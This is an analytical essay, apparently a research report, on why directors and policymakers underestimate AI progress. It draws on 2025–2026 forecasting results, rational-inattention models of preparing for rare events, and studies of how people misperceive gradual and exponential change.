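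People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. The AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Nearly three-quarters claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the results:

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
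|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
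| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, somewhat high on one and too low on the other two. Their largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability. Some of them hadn't extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

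Revenue surprised them much more. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but even from the correct one, the two- to threefold annual growth that many expected would have produced at most $19.2 billion. Participants could also give a range they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. These ranges contained the result 70% to 87% of the time on the tests but only 58% of the time on revenue.

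This counts against the view that adoption lags far behind capability, because these forecasters were more optimistic about AI than almost anyone and still underestimated how much people would pay for it. Public concern rose much less than they expected, which counts against Barnett's view. But it may be a poor measure of attention, because respondents were asked for the country's single most important problem, and someone can worry a good deal about AI and still answer "inflation".

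### The forecasts scored in 2026

Most forecasts checked during 2026 had underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, while AI experts did better but were still too cautious. The leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, because developments they expected within six months took six to eighteen. Todd also guessed too low in a March 2025 article that many readers accused of repeating industry hype.

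In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. METR's better-known time horizon uses 50%. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts had expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks.

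The size of the error depended on the task. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checked ten predictions made in January and found AI passing milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. Progress was furthest ahead in mathematics, where several systems earned full marks at the 2026 olympiad. But no AI was known to have organised a wedding for 100 guests, and it was unclear whether one could manage a child's birthday party. Planning a wedding means dealing with caterers, venues and relatives, and Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the slowest progress on that kind of work.

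Until recently, the boldest forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it did. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the pace at 70% to 90% and identified public attention to AI as the scenario's biggest error. A policymaker who had discounted *AI 2027* as too fast would have been right for more than a year.

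The project's view then changed sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping. If that is right, a year's delay loses more protection than it used to. A board that sensibly chose to wait in 2024, expecting to lose 30% of the protection, could now be losing 60% without having reconsidered its decision.

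The forecasting record is a better excuse for directors who missed the trend than a reason to wait. A director who failed to foresee this pace did no worse than forecasters selected for their accuracy. But waiting works only if the people watching for danger see it in time, and they have often been late to see advances in AI's capabilities. Capability is not the same as harm, though, and in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with how much long-run risk they saw, so those who underestimated AI's test scores may still have been right about its dangers.

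### A test for moving too little

A list of missed forecasts can't prove under-updating. The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko developed a test that uses the way forecasts change. It needs forecasts of the same outcome made at different times. The *revision* is the new forecast minus the old one, and the *error* is the outcome minus the new forecast. With enough of these pairs, a researcher can estimate *b* in

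error = *a* + *b* × revision + noise.

If forecasters use new evidence fully, their revisions don't predict their remaining errors, and *b* is zero. If *b* is positive, outcomes tend to be higher than the new forecast after an upward revision, which means the forecasters revised in the right direction but too little. A negative *b* means that they revised too much.

Suppose the evidence justifies raising a forecast from 40 to 60, and a cautious director raises it to 50. Her revision is 10, and on average the outcome will be another 10 above her new forecast, so *b* is 1. In general, someone who moves a fraction *k* of the way to the justified forecast has *b* = (1 − *k*)/*k*, so moving 80% of the way gives a *b* of 0.25.

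If each director knows only part of the evidence and weighs that part perfectly, the board's average forecast will still move less than all the evidence together would justify, because nobody has seen everything. A positive *b* for the board's average could therefore arise because directors don't share what they know, even if none of them is stubborn.

Published AI forecasts provide little of the data this test needs, and the available data conflict. Before OpenAI announced o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above, according to Epoch AI. Because the forecast rose past the eventual result, this case suggests a slight overreaction.

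The AI Futures Project's revisions look more like under-updating. Its forecast dates moved later during 2025. Then, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one author moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the project's dates moved earlier again in August and November. Forecasters who use all their evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. But if each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time, so this run is only weak evidence of under-updating.

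Collecting more AI forecasts would help less than it seems, because most of them follow the same trend. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in the AI Digest survey rise together, perhaps because one general capability drives them all. If *n* results each have a correlation of *r* with every other, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent results. At a correlation of 0.8, five tests are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and fifty tests are worth hardly more.

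The superforecasters' probabilities for the four AI results in the 2022 tournament, including the olympiad result, multiply to about 3 in 100,000. That would be a serious failure if the four were independent. If a single unexpected advance in language models lay behind all of them, the chance of seeing all four could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities, and the misses would amount to one bad surprise. The forecasts scored in 2026 overlap in the same way, since most of them cover the same period of unusually fast progress.

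More independent evidence has to come from slower periods of AI progress or from other technologies. The 2022 tournament provides a little. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the participants who underestimated AI progress had overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also predicted that machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air would remove 32 times as much as the machines actually did. The experts' forecasts were further off on both. If these forecasters had a general habit of underestimating technological change, we would expect them to have been too cautious about hydrogen as well.

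## How costly attention leads to poor preparation for rare events

Unlike the forecasters in these contests, most directors and ministers have not agreed to spend time thinking about AI. A director with about six working weeks a year for everything her company does can't study most of what she receives. *Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of the field, opens with the social scientist Herbert Simon's 1971 description of the general problem: "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Economists have since built models of how people divide their attention. These models explain fairly well why sensible people prepare badly for unlikely events, but they explain less well why anyone would stay behind a steady trend.

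### Measuring attention in bits

The economist Christopher Sims developed the theory of rational inattention to explain why people respond slowly to news that anyone can look up. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) assumed that the outside world can influence a person's actions only through a channel of limited capacity, like an internet connection. He measured that capacity in bits, the unit of information theory.

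One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For other odds, the average information in the answer is the entropy,

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of a yes. A question with a 1% chance of a yes carries only about 0.08 bits, because the answer is nearly always the expected one.

For a quantity such as a test score, information is the amount by which uncertainty shrinks. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve,

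bits = ½ log₂ (variance before / variance after),

so each extra bit divides the variance by four and halves the typical error. Suppose a director expects next year's capability score to fall within 20 points of her best guess. One bit of information narrows this to 10 points, a second to 5 and a third to 2.5. Each bit gains her less than the one before, so at some point she does better to think about something else.

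Rational inattention concerns the effort of reading and thinking about information that is already available. Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, distinguishes this effort from the cost of delivery, such as a subscription, and from the cost of finding out something that nobody knows yet. His example is the head of a drug company who approves a clinical trial with even odds of success. The trial yields one bit of information, but so does stepping outside to see whether it is raining, if rain is equally likely, so bits are a poor measure of what an investigation costs. A board can have the Epoch scores delivered for almost nothing, but its directors must still work out what the scores mean. If nobody has tested whether a new model can carry out a cyberattack, a board that doesn't know the answer isn't being inattentive in this sense.

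People with limited capacity also choose what kind of information to gather, based on the decision they face. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt give the example of an employer deciding whether to hire an applicant. She needs to know whether the applicant is good enough, but gains nothing from learning by how much. She will rarely turn down an outstanding candidate or hire a terrible one, and most of her mistakes will involve people near the borderline. A board that asks each quarter only whether AI requires a decision now is in a similar position, because it can correctly answer "no" six times in a row without learning how close it has come to "yes".

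In some models people have a fixed number of bits, and in others they can buy as many as they like at a price. *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017) describes this price as what the manager's attention would be worth on other tasks. Either way, the theory adds one new number to standard economics, which makes it easier to test than a theory with a separate explanation for every mistake.

### Preparing for a one-in-a-hundred event

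*Inattention to Rare Events* (Maćkowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) uses a model to explain why hardly anyone was prepared for the collapse of the bank Lehman Brothers, the European debt crisis or the Fukushima nuclear accident. In the model, tomorrow will be either normal or unusual, and people must decide today what they would do in each case because they will have no time to think once tomorrow arrives. They know how likely each case is but are unsure of the best action. Thinking about a case makes them less unsure, but they have a limited number of bits of information to divide between the two.

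The cost of a mistake grows with the square of its size, so

expected loss after thinking = expected loss without thinking × 2^(−2 × bits).

Each bit spent on a case therefore removes three-quarters of the remaining expected loss in that case. People who divide their bits as well as possible will reach the point where

probability of the rare event × expected loss if it occurs = probability of normal times × expected loss in normal times.

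If the left side were larger, they could reduce their total expected loss by moving a little thought from normal times to the rare event. For an event with a 1% chance, the two sides are equal when the expected loss if it happens is 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 times as large as in normal times.

One of Maćkowiak and Wiederholt's numerical examples, converted into dollars, shows how uneven preparation can be. Suppose a company that acts on its first guess would lose an average of $100 million whether times are normal or a rare event occurs, and it has 3.33 bits of attention to divide between the two cases. It uses nearly all of them on normal times, which reduces the expected loss there to $1 million, while the expected loss in the rare event falls only to $99 million. With less than about 3.31 bits, the company would not think about the rare event at all. The loss in the rare event would then no longer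 be 99 times the loss in normal times, because the company would also make larger mistakes in normal times.

If a first guess in the rare event would cost $10 billion instead of $100 million, the company splits its thinking almost evenly between the rare event and normal times. It reduces the expected loss in the rare event to $990 million and accepts an expected loss of $10 million in normal times. The loss in the rare event is still 99 times larger, even though the company has given both nearly equal thought. A very bad outcome in a rare event is therefore poor evidence that people had ignored it. A low probability also doesn't by itself justify ignoring an AI catastrophe, since a large enough loss would make it worth a good deal of thought.

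The figure of 99 depends on measuring thought in bits. If each hour of thought instead worked like one more independent opinion, doubling the hours would halve the variance. The expected loss in a 1% event would then be about ten times (the square root of 99) the normal one. People would still prepare less for the rare event, but the gap would be much smaller.

The basic model also assumes that people know the probability of the event, but in an extension they learn it from experience using Bayes' rule. They start with the correct estimate of 1% and lower it to 0.5% after 100 quiet periods. If the event then happens, their estimate doubles to about 1%. When the true probability is 1%, the chance of 100 quiet periods in a row is more than one in three, so people can reason correctly, still estimate half the true probability, and prepare even less. The true probability is constant in this example.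 If AI is making an accident more likely each year, a quiet record is an even worse guide to the current risk.

### What makes preparation worse

A low probability harms preparation most when ordinary experience doesn't help people handle the emergency. The staff of a nuclear power station can become very good at running it on a normal day but never learn how to run it when the electricity fails. If the best actions in the two situations have a correlation of 0.5, knowing exactly what to do on a normal day removes only 25% of the variance in the best action during a power failure, because the share removed is the square of the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.8 removes only 64%. Similarly, a board that has learned to supervise a customer-service chatbot may know little about what to do when AI can perform most of the company's work.

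People also prepare less well when they gain by doing what others do. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt suggest that managers are punished less if their company fails when others are failing too, and that policymakers need their colleagues' support to pass a bill. If nobody else is preparing for an event, each person has less reason to prepare for it.

In the example with 3.33 bits and equal stakes, people acting independently ignore events with a probability below about 1%. That threshold rises to about 3.7% if what others do counts for half in determining the best action. As this influence grows, a small rise in an event's probability can produce a large shift in attention. If the influence is strong enough, there can be more than one stable outcome, and whether a group prepares may depend on what its members expect of one another.

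There is little direct evidence for this influence. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt note that at 14 of 15 leading US and European banks, the chief executive in 2010 had already been chief executive or a senior insider before September 2008. They take this as a sign that bank managers suffered little for failing together. But boards may have wanted experienced people during a crisis, and the paper doesn't compare these banks with banks that failed alone.

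In a 2014 revision of the paper, Maćkowiak and Wiederholt examine three disasters in more detail. At Fukushima in March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the reactors' cooling systems. Workers needed to release pressure from one reactor, but the emergency manual had no instructions for doing so without electricity. They improvised through the night, and the next day a hydrogen explosion destroyed the reactor building. In June 2009, officials of Tepco, which ran the plant, had attended a safety meeting where someone raised a similar earthquake and tsunami that struck the region in 869.

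The missing instructions fit the model, but they don't establish that inattention was the cause. The manual would have had the same gap if Tepco's managers had played down a tsunami warning because it would have been expensive to accept, or if they had believed the warning and moved too slowly.

Maćkowiak and Wiederholt used the price of insurance against default to estimate the probability that Lehman would default within a year. The estimate averaged 0.2% before August 2007 and 3% from then until the bank collapsed in September 2008. For the Greek government, it averaged 0.2% before Lehman's collapse and 3% from then until the first rescue in May 2010. US officials nevertheless spent almost all of Lehman's last weekend trying to arrange a sale. European officials worked mainly on the terms of a loan to Greece, and Maćkowiak and Wiederholt know of no planning for an orderly default during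 those months.

According to the model, a fifteenfold rise in the probability of default should have led officials who were already giving it some thought to raise their attention to it by about one bit, enough to remove roughly three-quarters of the expected loss. Officials could rationally have kept ignoring default only if they had started far below the point at which it was worth any thought. All three cases ended in disaster, so they don't show how often people with similar incentives prepared well.

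### When society would want more preparation

Poor preparation for rare events can be the best response available to people with limited attention. In the model, planners divide their attention as well as anyone with the same capacity could, provided they bear all the losses and don't affect one another. A regulator who forced them to think more about emergencies would make their mistakes in normal times worse. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt ask whether this might apply to the rule that airline passengers must hear about water landings on every flight.

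Limited liability changes that conclusion, because the law generally limits shareholders' losses to the money they have invested. Suppose an accident would cost $5 billion if a company had no plan and $2 billion if it had one, but the shareholders have only $1 billion at stake. They lose $1 billion either way, so the plan is worth nothing to them. But the plan would save everyone else $3 billion in an accident, so if the chance of an accident is 1%, society should be willing to pay up to $30 million for it.

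Maćkowiak and Wiederholt prove that limited liability shifts attention away from rare events even when it offers the same protection in normal times. People are already less prepared for the rare event, so their mistakes there are larger and more often reach the limit on losses. This reduces the benefit of thinking about the rare event, so they prepare for it even less than before. The proof assumes that mistakes of the same size do equal harm in both situations. It also assumes that the protection begins only when a mistake exceeds about 1.7 times the standard deviation of the uncertainty that would remain without limited liability.

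Society still bears the losses beyond the limit, so people prepare less than would be best for society. *Lack of Preparation for Rare Events* (2018), the published version of the paper, calls such people "consciously unprepared". They know the event could happen but have decided not to work out what they would do.

The argument applies best to companies that could do more damage than they are worth, such as a developer whose model might help someone start an epidemic. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt extend it to government officials, whose personal losses are also limited if a policy fails. It fits officials less closely, because an official may care about her reputation or the public much more than a shareholder cares about strangers.

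Limited liability also makes it harder to distinguish inattention from bad incentives. A director may truly not know how her company would handle a dangerous AI model because knowing would not benefit its shareholders. A legal duty to plan could do more than a shorter briefing, which would make the subject easier to learn but give her no more reason to learn it. Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt see the result as a possible justification for "living wills", the plans that US law requires the most important financial institutions to prepare for their own orderly failure.

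When people copy one another, it is harder to say how much preparation is best for society. A company that thinks harder about an emergency improves the average response, which can benefit others, but it also makes that response vary more with circumstances, which gives others more to work out. Maćkowiak and Wiederholt show that people may prepare too little or too much, depending on which effect is stronger. Angeletos and Sastry (2024), in *Inattentive Economies*, study whole markets and find that if attention has the kind of cost that Sims proposed, an economy with no other defects can be efficient however inattentive its members are. With other kinds of cost, people can make one another's thinking harder, and regulating markets or simplifying prices may help.

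### Following a trend with limited attention

The rare-event model describes a plan that people make before a sudden change. With AI, boards and governments more often have to keep up with many small changes. Suppose a director has an estimate of what AI can do and forms a noisy impression of the latest systems each quarter. She moves her estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (impression − old estimate).

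The size of *K* depends on how much she can take in. Luo and Young (2014), in *Signal Extraction and Rational Inattention*, derive it for a person with a fixed capacity. If the capacity is κ bits per period, their result becomes

*K* = 1 − 2^(−2κ).

A director with no capacity has a *K* of zero and never changes her estimate. With a capacity of about 0.21 bits per quarter, her *K* is 0.25, so she closes 25% of the gap each quarter.

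Now suppose that the true level rises by *d* every quarter but she expects no rise. Call the average gap at the end of a quarter *G*. During the next quarter the gap widens to *G* + *d*, and she then closes a share *K* of it, leaving (1 − *K*)(*G* + *d*). The gap stops growing when this equals *G*, which gives

*G* = (1 − *K*)*d* / *K*.

With *K* at 0.25, she ends up nine months of progress behind. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every quarter, her estimate is too low by three doublings, or a factor of eight, so she thinks AI can manage two-hour tasks when it can manage sixteen-hour ones. If she started with a correct estimate, she would be about two doublings behind after a year and 2.7 behind after two years. From then on, her estimate would nearly double every quarter, so she could easily feel that she was keeping up.

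Small differences in attention have a large effect on the lag:

| Bits per quarter | Share of the gap closed (*K*) | Lag in doublings | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 13% | 6.7 | 106 |
| 0.21 | 25% | 3.0 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 1.0 | 2 |
| 1.00 | 75% | 0.3 | 1.3 |

One bit of information a quarter is enough to remove most of the lag, so the model can produce a very large lag only if the director is learning almost nothing. This could be true even on a board that discusses AI at every meeting, because an hour's discussion doesn't convey a fixed amount of information, and a director could sit through a long presentation without learning much about the trend.

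Predicting the future by averaging the past causes the same kind of lag as limited attention. According to Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, a forecast that averages the last *m* readings lags a trend by about (*m* + 1)/2 periods, the average age of its data. A board that expects next quarter to look like the average of the last seven will be four quarters behind when next quarter arrives. The director with a *K* of 0.25 will also be four quarters behind, since she is three quarters behind today and expects no further progress.

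### Why the errors would all be on one side

The lag disappears if the director expects the trend. She adds *d* to her estimate each quarter before looking at the latest systems, so she has only the old gap left to close. A share 1 − *K* of it remains after one quarter, (1 − *K*)² after two, and eventually almost nothing. Her capacity is the same and her impressions are just as noisy, so she still makes mistakes, but her estimate is too high about as often as too low.

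Costly attention can therefore explain why people make large errors, but not why they keep erring in the same direction. They would do that only if they were also wrong about the trend, as most of the forecasters whose predictions were checked in 2026 were.

An unexpected change of pace can make even a well-informed person fall behind for a while. Epoch AI estimates that growth in its index of AI capabilities sped up from 6 points a year to 14. A director who still expected the old pace would underestimate progress by 2 points each quarter, and with a *K* of 0.25 she would end up 6 points behind, compared with 10.5 if she expected no progress at all. But each new score would exceed her forecast by about 8 points on average. Her impressions are noisy, so she might miss the pattern at first, but if she kept track of her surprises she should eventually revise the pace she expects.

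A director might not keep track of AI test scores from year to year. Schwartzstein's *Selective Attention and Learning* models people who pay attention to information only if they already believe it helps them predict something, and who can't later recall what they didn't take in. If the director thinks last year's scores are irrelevant, she won't remember them and will have nothing to compare with this year's.

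According to *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023), a wrong belief can last if it leads people to ignore the evidence against it. They discover the mistake only if something looks wrong in the information they do consider relevant. A director who watches only revenue, for example, might learn about an AI trend only when customers start to leave. The paper also uses this idea to explain why a fresh perspective is valuable in organisations, since a newcomer may not share the assumption about what can safely be ignored.

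People may keep a wrong belief even if they compare it with alternatives. Ba shows in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* that a simple wrong model, if firmly held, can outlast a complicated correct one even with unlimited data. The belief that AI will improve a little and then level off is simple enough to persist in this way.

These theories explain how a false belief survives, but not why so many people would start out underestimating AI. A director who expected AI to advance much faster than it does could ignore contrary evidence in the same way, and her forecasts would all be too high. The tendency to underestimate must therefore have another cause. For instance, people may perceive gradual change poorly, or they may prefer to believe that their company's plans are safe.

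### Cheaper information and higher stakes

Rational inattention makes clear predictions about when people should pay more attention. In one of the simplest models in the review by Maćkowiak and colleagues, a manager pays a price for each unit of information and chooses how closely to follow a changing quantity. The share of a change that reaches her decision is

1 − cost / (2 × stakes × variance),

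or zero if that is negative. The stakes measure how much a mistake costs her, and the variance measures how uncertain she was beforehand. Suppose she starts with a share of 50%. Halving the cost of information raises it to 75%, and so does doubling the stakes. Halving the stakes reduces it to zero.

If information is far from worth its attention cost to a person, a modest cut in that cost changes nothing. When the cost is six times the stakes multiplied by the variance, halving the cost still leaves her with a share of zero. So a clearer briefing that has no effect on a board doesn't refute the theory, but the theory would be hard to defend if a series of briefings with much lower attention costs also had no effect.

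People seem to pay more attention when more depends on it. Maćkowiak and colleagues describe a survey of managers in New Zealand, who knew more about the economy if they expected to change their prices soon or faced more competitors. In Brazil, professional forecasters could update their inflation forecasts whenever they liked, but took part in a contest once a month. On contest days, when being right was worth more but the information was no easier to understand, more of them updated and their forecasts were much more accurate.

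Attention should also rise with uncertainty. US fund managers' investments followed economy-wide shocks more closely in recessions, when those shocks were larger, and company-specific shocks more closely in booms. Inflation forecasts adjusted faster in the turbulent 1970s and early 1980s than in the calmer years that followed. Steady trends are more predictable, so a board has more reason to watch a customer who might leave at any moment than an AI benchmark score that rises by 3 or 4 points every quarter, even if the score will matter more in the end.

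How far people can respond depends on whether they can find more attention. Luo and Young show that a person with fixed capacity has the same *K* however turbulent the world becomes. If she can instead get more information, with each extra unit no harder to obtain than the last, she gets more as turbulence increases, and her *K* rises. A board with a full agenda and four meetings a year resembles the first case, and one that can add a meeting or form a committee resembles the second. Boards have been giving AI more time, so their attention is evidently not completely fixed.

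Maćkowiak and colleagues suggest that the theory works best for choices people make repeatedly, and less well for unfamiliar ones, because repetition gives people the chance to learn what is worth watching. An experienced driver knows where to look for road signs, but is unlikely to pick out the most useful information in time if the car in front bursts a tyre and spins. Most boards have never had to decide what to do about machines that may replace much of their workforce. They may be watching the wrong things, and a model that assumes they have chosen well what to watch would not account for that mistake.

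Some evidence contradicts the theory. If attention depends only on costs and stakes, it shouldn't matter whether the news is likely to be pleasant. Yet in one study that Maćkowiak and colleagues cite, people were considerably more likely to check their financial accounts when they expected a higher balance. In another, investors logged in less after the market had fallen and when it was unusually volatile. Under the theory, they should have logged in more during volatile periods, because each look at an account is then more informative.

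## How people perceive gradual change and small probabilities

The way people perceive slow change might explain why so many would underestimate AI rather than overestimate it. Limited attention can leave a director far behind a trend, but it doesn't explain why the errors would lean in one direction. Psychologists and economists have studied how people perceive change by giving them a short series of data, such as temperatures, infections or coloured balls, and asking what it means. The subjects have very little to read and have agreed to read it, so a crowded agenda can't explain their mistakes.

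### Temperatures and frozen lakes

In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (Liu, Snell and colleagues, 2025), 799 Americans judged how much climate change had affected a fictional town with cold winters. One group saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The other saw whether the town's lake had frozen over in each of those years. The trends were equally strong, but on a scale of 1 to 10, the group that saw the lake record rated the impact 7.5 on average, and the group that saw temperatures rated it 6.6.

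The gap is 0.40 standard deviations, a modest effect. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who saw the lake record would give the higher rating about 61% of the time. The gap was slightly larger (0.49) with records from real lakes. It remained when Liu and colleagues drew a trend line through the temperatures, so it can't come only from people failing to spot the trend. People who saw only the lake record also thought the temperature had changed more than people who saw the temperatures did.

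In a further experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw lake records thought the pattern had changed markedly at some point, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The data contained no such change. People who thought there was one rated the impact higher, whichever graph they saw.

Liu and colleagues attribute the illusion to how people treat noise. Temperatures go up and down every year, so a viewer can dismiss a small rise as ordinary variation. A change in a yes-or-no record is harder to dismiss this way, because if frozen winters become rarer, the chance of freezing has probably changed. A computer model that used Bayes' rule to search for a sudden change produced the same illusion. The model was built on the false assumption that a single sudden change had occurred, and with that assumption a gradual trend can look abrupt even when the calculations are correct.

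A director who dismisses a three-point rise in AI scores as noise because the scores have a six-point uncertainty is responding much as people did to the temperatures. She might take more notice of a list of things AI can and can't do. But a lake can freeze in some years and not in others, so a record of whether it froze each year shows the trend. An AI milestone usually changes from "no" to "yes" only once, and a yes-or-no record gives no warning before that happens.

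The experiment also doesn't show which group was right, because there is no correct answer to how affected an imaginary town is. The people who saw temperatures may have underreacted, or those who saw the lake record may have overreacted.

### Getting used to change

People also get used to change. Daniel Pauly called this a *shifting baseline* in 1995, because each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal. This differs from a lagging estimate, because a director with a shifting baseline may know exactly what the newest AI systems can do but feel no concern because she compares them with last year's.

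Suppose a board member would ask for a strategy review if AI scores rose 15 points above what she considers normal, and scores rise by 3.5 points a quarter. If "normal" means the level when she joined the board, she will ask for the review after five quarters. If it means the level a year ago, scores will never be more than 14 points above normal, so she will never ask.

The evidence here is weaker. Liu and colleagues cite a survey of Floridians in which many people couldn't detect five years of rising temperatures, and in which personal beliefs and party loyalty influenced their sense of risk more than the temperatures did. But Liu's own subjects saw eighty years of data in one sitting, so they had no time to get used to the change. The paper leaves open whether people would adapt more slowly to a lake that abruptly stopped freezing.

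Something similar may happen to forecasts of artificial general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon", in which forecasters place it about 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked, although the finding comes from a small set of predictions. Forecasts can also change abruptly. The median date AI researchers gave for human-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a similar survey a year later.

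### Growth that doubles

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate anything that grows by a constant percentage, usually because people extend it in a nearly straight line.

During the coronavirus pandemic, researchers could study how people misjudge exponential growth while those misjudgments mattered. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in March 2020 to estimate the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. People guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. So they knew the virus was spreading but misjudged the shape of the growth curve.

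Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 Swiss students a simpler problem. A country has 974 cases, and the number grows by 26% a day. How many will it have in 30 days? Someone who adds 26% of the original number each day gets

974 × (1 + 0.26 × 30) ≈ 8,600,

but each day's growth builds on the day before, so the answer is

974 × 1.26³⁰ ≈ 1,000,000.

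The median student answered 15,000, much closer to the straight line than to the truth.

Other students got the same problem in a different form. Some were told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. Some were asked how long the country would take to reach a million cases, instead of how many it would have after 30 days. The table shows the share of students who underestimated the growth.

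| Description of growth | Asked for the number of cases | Asked for the number of days |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 90% | 42% |
| Doubling every three days | 67% | 21% |

People who underestimate growth also underestimate the benefit of early action, as the students did when asked about slowing the disease. Measures that cut daily growth from 26% to 9% would prevent about 985,000 cases in 30 days, but the median estimate from students who worked with percentages was 8,600. When the question used doubling times and asked how much time the country would gain, the median answer was 50 days, which was exactly right.

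Knowing about the bias didn't protect the students from it, but practical instructions helped in other experiments. In one study, Lammers and colleagues told all participants the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then asked for the number 15 days later. People who made four intermediate guesses gave final estimates 2.7 times as high as those of people who answered directly, and were more willing to support social distancing. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, found a similarly strong bias among German students eight months into the pandemic. A short lesson again reduced the bias and raised support for restrictions.

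With AI, the size of the mistake would depend on the measure. Suppose the longest task that AI can complete doubles every quarter and has just gone from four hours to eight. A director who expects another four hours each quarter will predict 24-hour tasks in a year, but the trend leads to 128 hours. If she follows the Epoch index instead, a straight-line forecast would work well, because the index has risen by a fairly steady number of points each year since late 2024. A chart with a logarithmic scale turns steady doubling into a straight line. However, *Is my visualization better than yours?*, by Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, reports that studies have produced conflicting results on whether people read such charts more accurately.

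Exponential growth bias is also a poor explanation for the professional forecasters' errors. Many of those who underestimated AI companies' revenue in 2025 expected it to double or triple within the year. They understood that it would compound but chose too low a rate. Other forecasts were about whether AI would win a mathematics medal by a given date, which is a single event rather than a quantity that grows.

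### Noticing that the pace has changed

A steady trend can also speed up, as Epoch's index did in 2024. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, studied how well people notice changes in the process behind their data. They begin with two companies that misjudged such changes. In the late 1970s, the bicycle maker Schwinn dismissed the mountain bike as a fad and lost its lead in the American market as a result. A decade later, Xerox saw Japanese chipmakers moving to X-ray manufacturing, concluded that the whole industry would follow, and reallocated a lot of money to prepare for a change that never happened.

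In their experiment, a computer drew coloured balls from a bin that held mostly red ones. Before any draw it might switch permanently to a bin that held mostly blue ones. After each of ten draws, subjects gave the probability that it had switched. Bayes' rule gives the right answer, and it depends heavily on the set-up. Suppose the red bin is 60% red, the blue bin is 60% blue and the chance of a switch before each draw is 5%. If the first ball is blue, the probability of a switch is

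(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.4) ≈ 7%.

If the bins are 90% red and 90% blue and the chance of a switch is 20%, the same blue ball makes it 69%.

Massey and Wu tested 40 University of Chicago students in twelve such set-ups. The percentages stayed on the screen, and accurate answers earned more money. A blue ball should typically have raised the students' estimates by about 16 percentage points, but it raised them by about 8. The median student reacted too little in eleven of the twelve set-ups. The shortfall was largest when the balls were most informative and a switch was most likely.

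Massey and Wu call this *system neglect*. People respond mainly to the signal they see and too little to how reliable it is or how often things change. The theory predicts that, relatively speaking, people overreact to weak signals in a stable world and underreact to strong signals in an unstable one.

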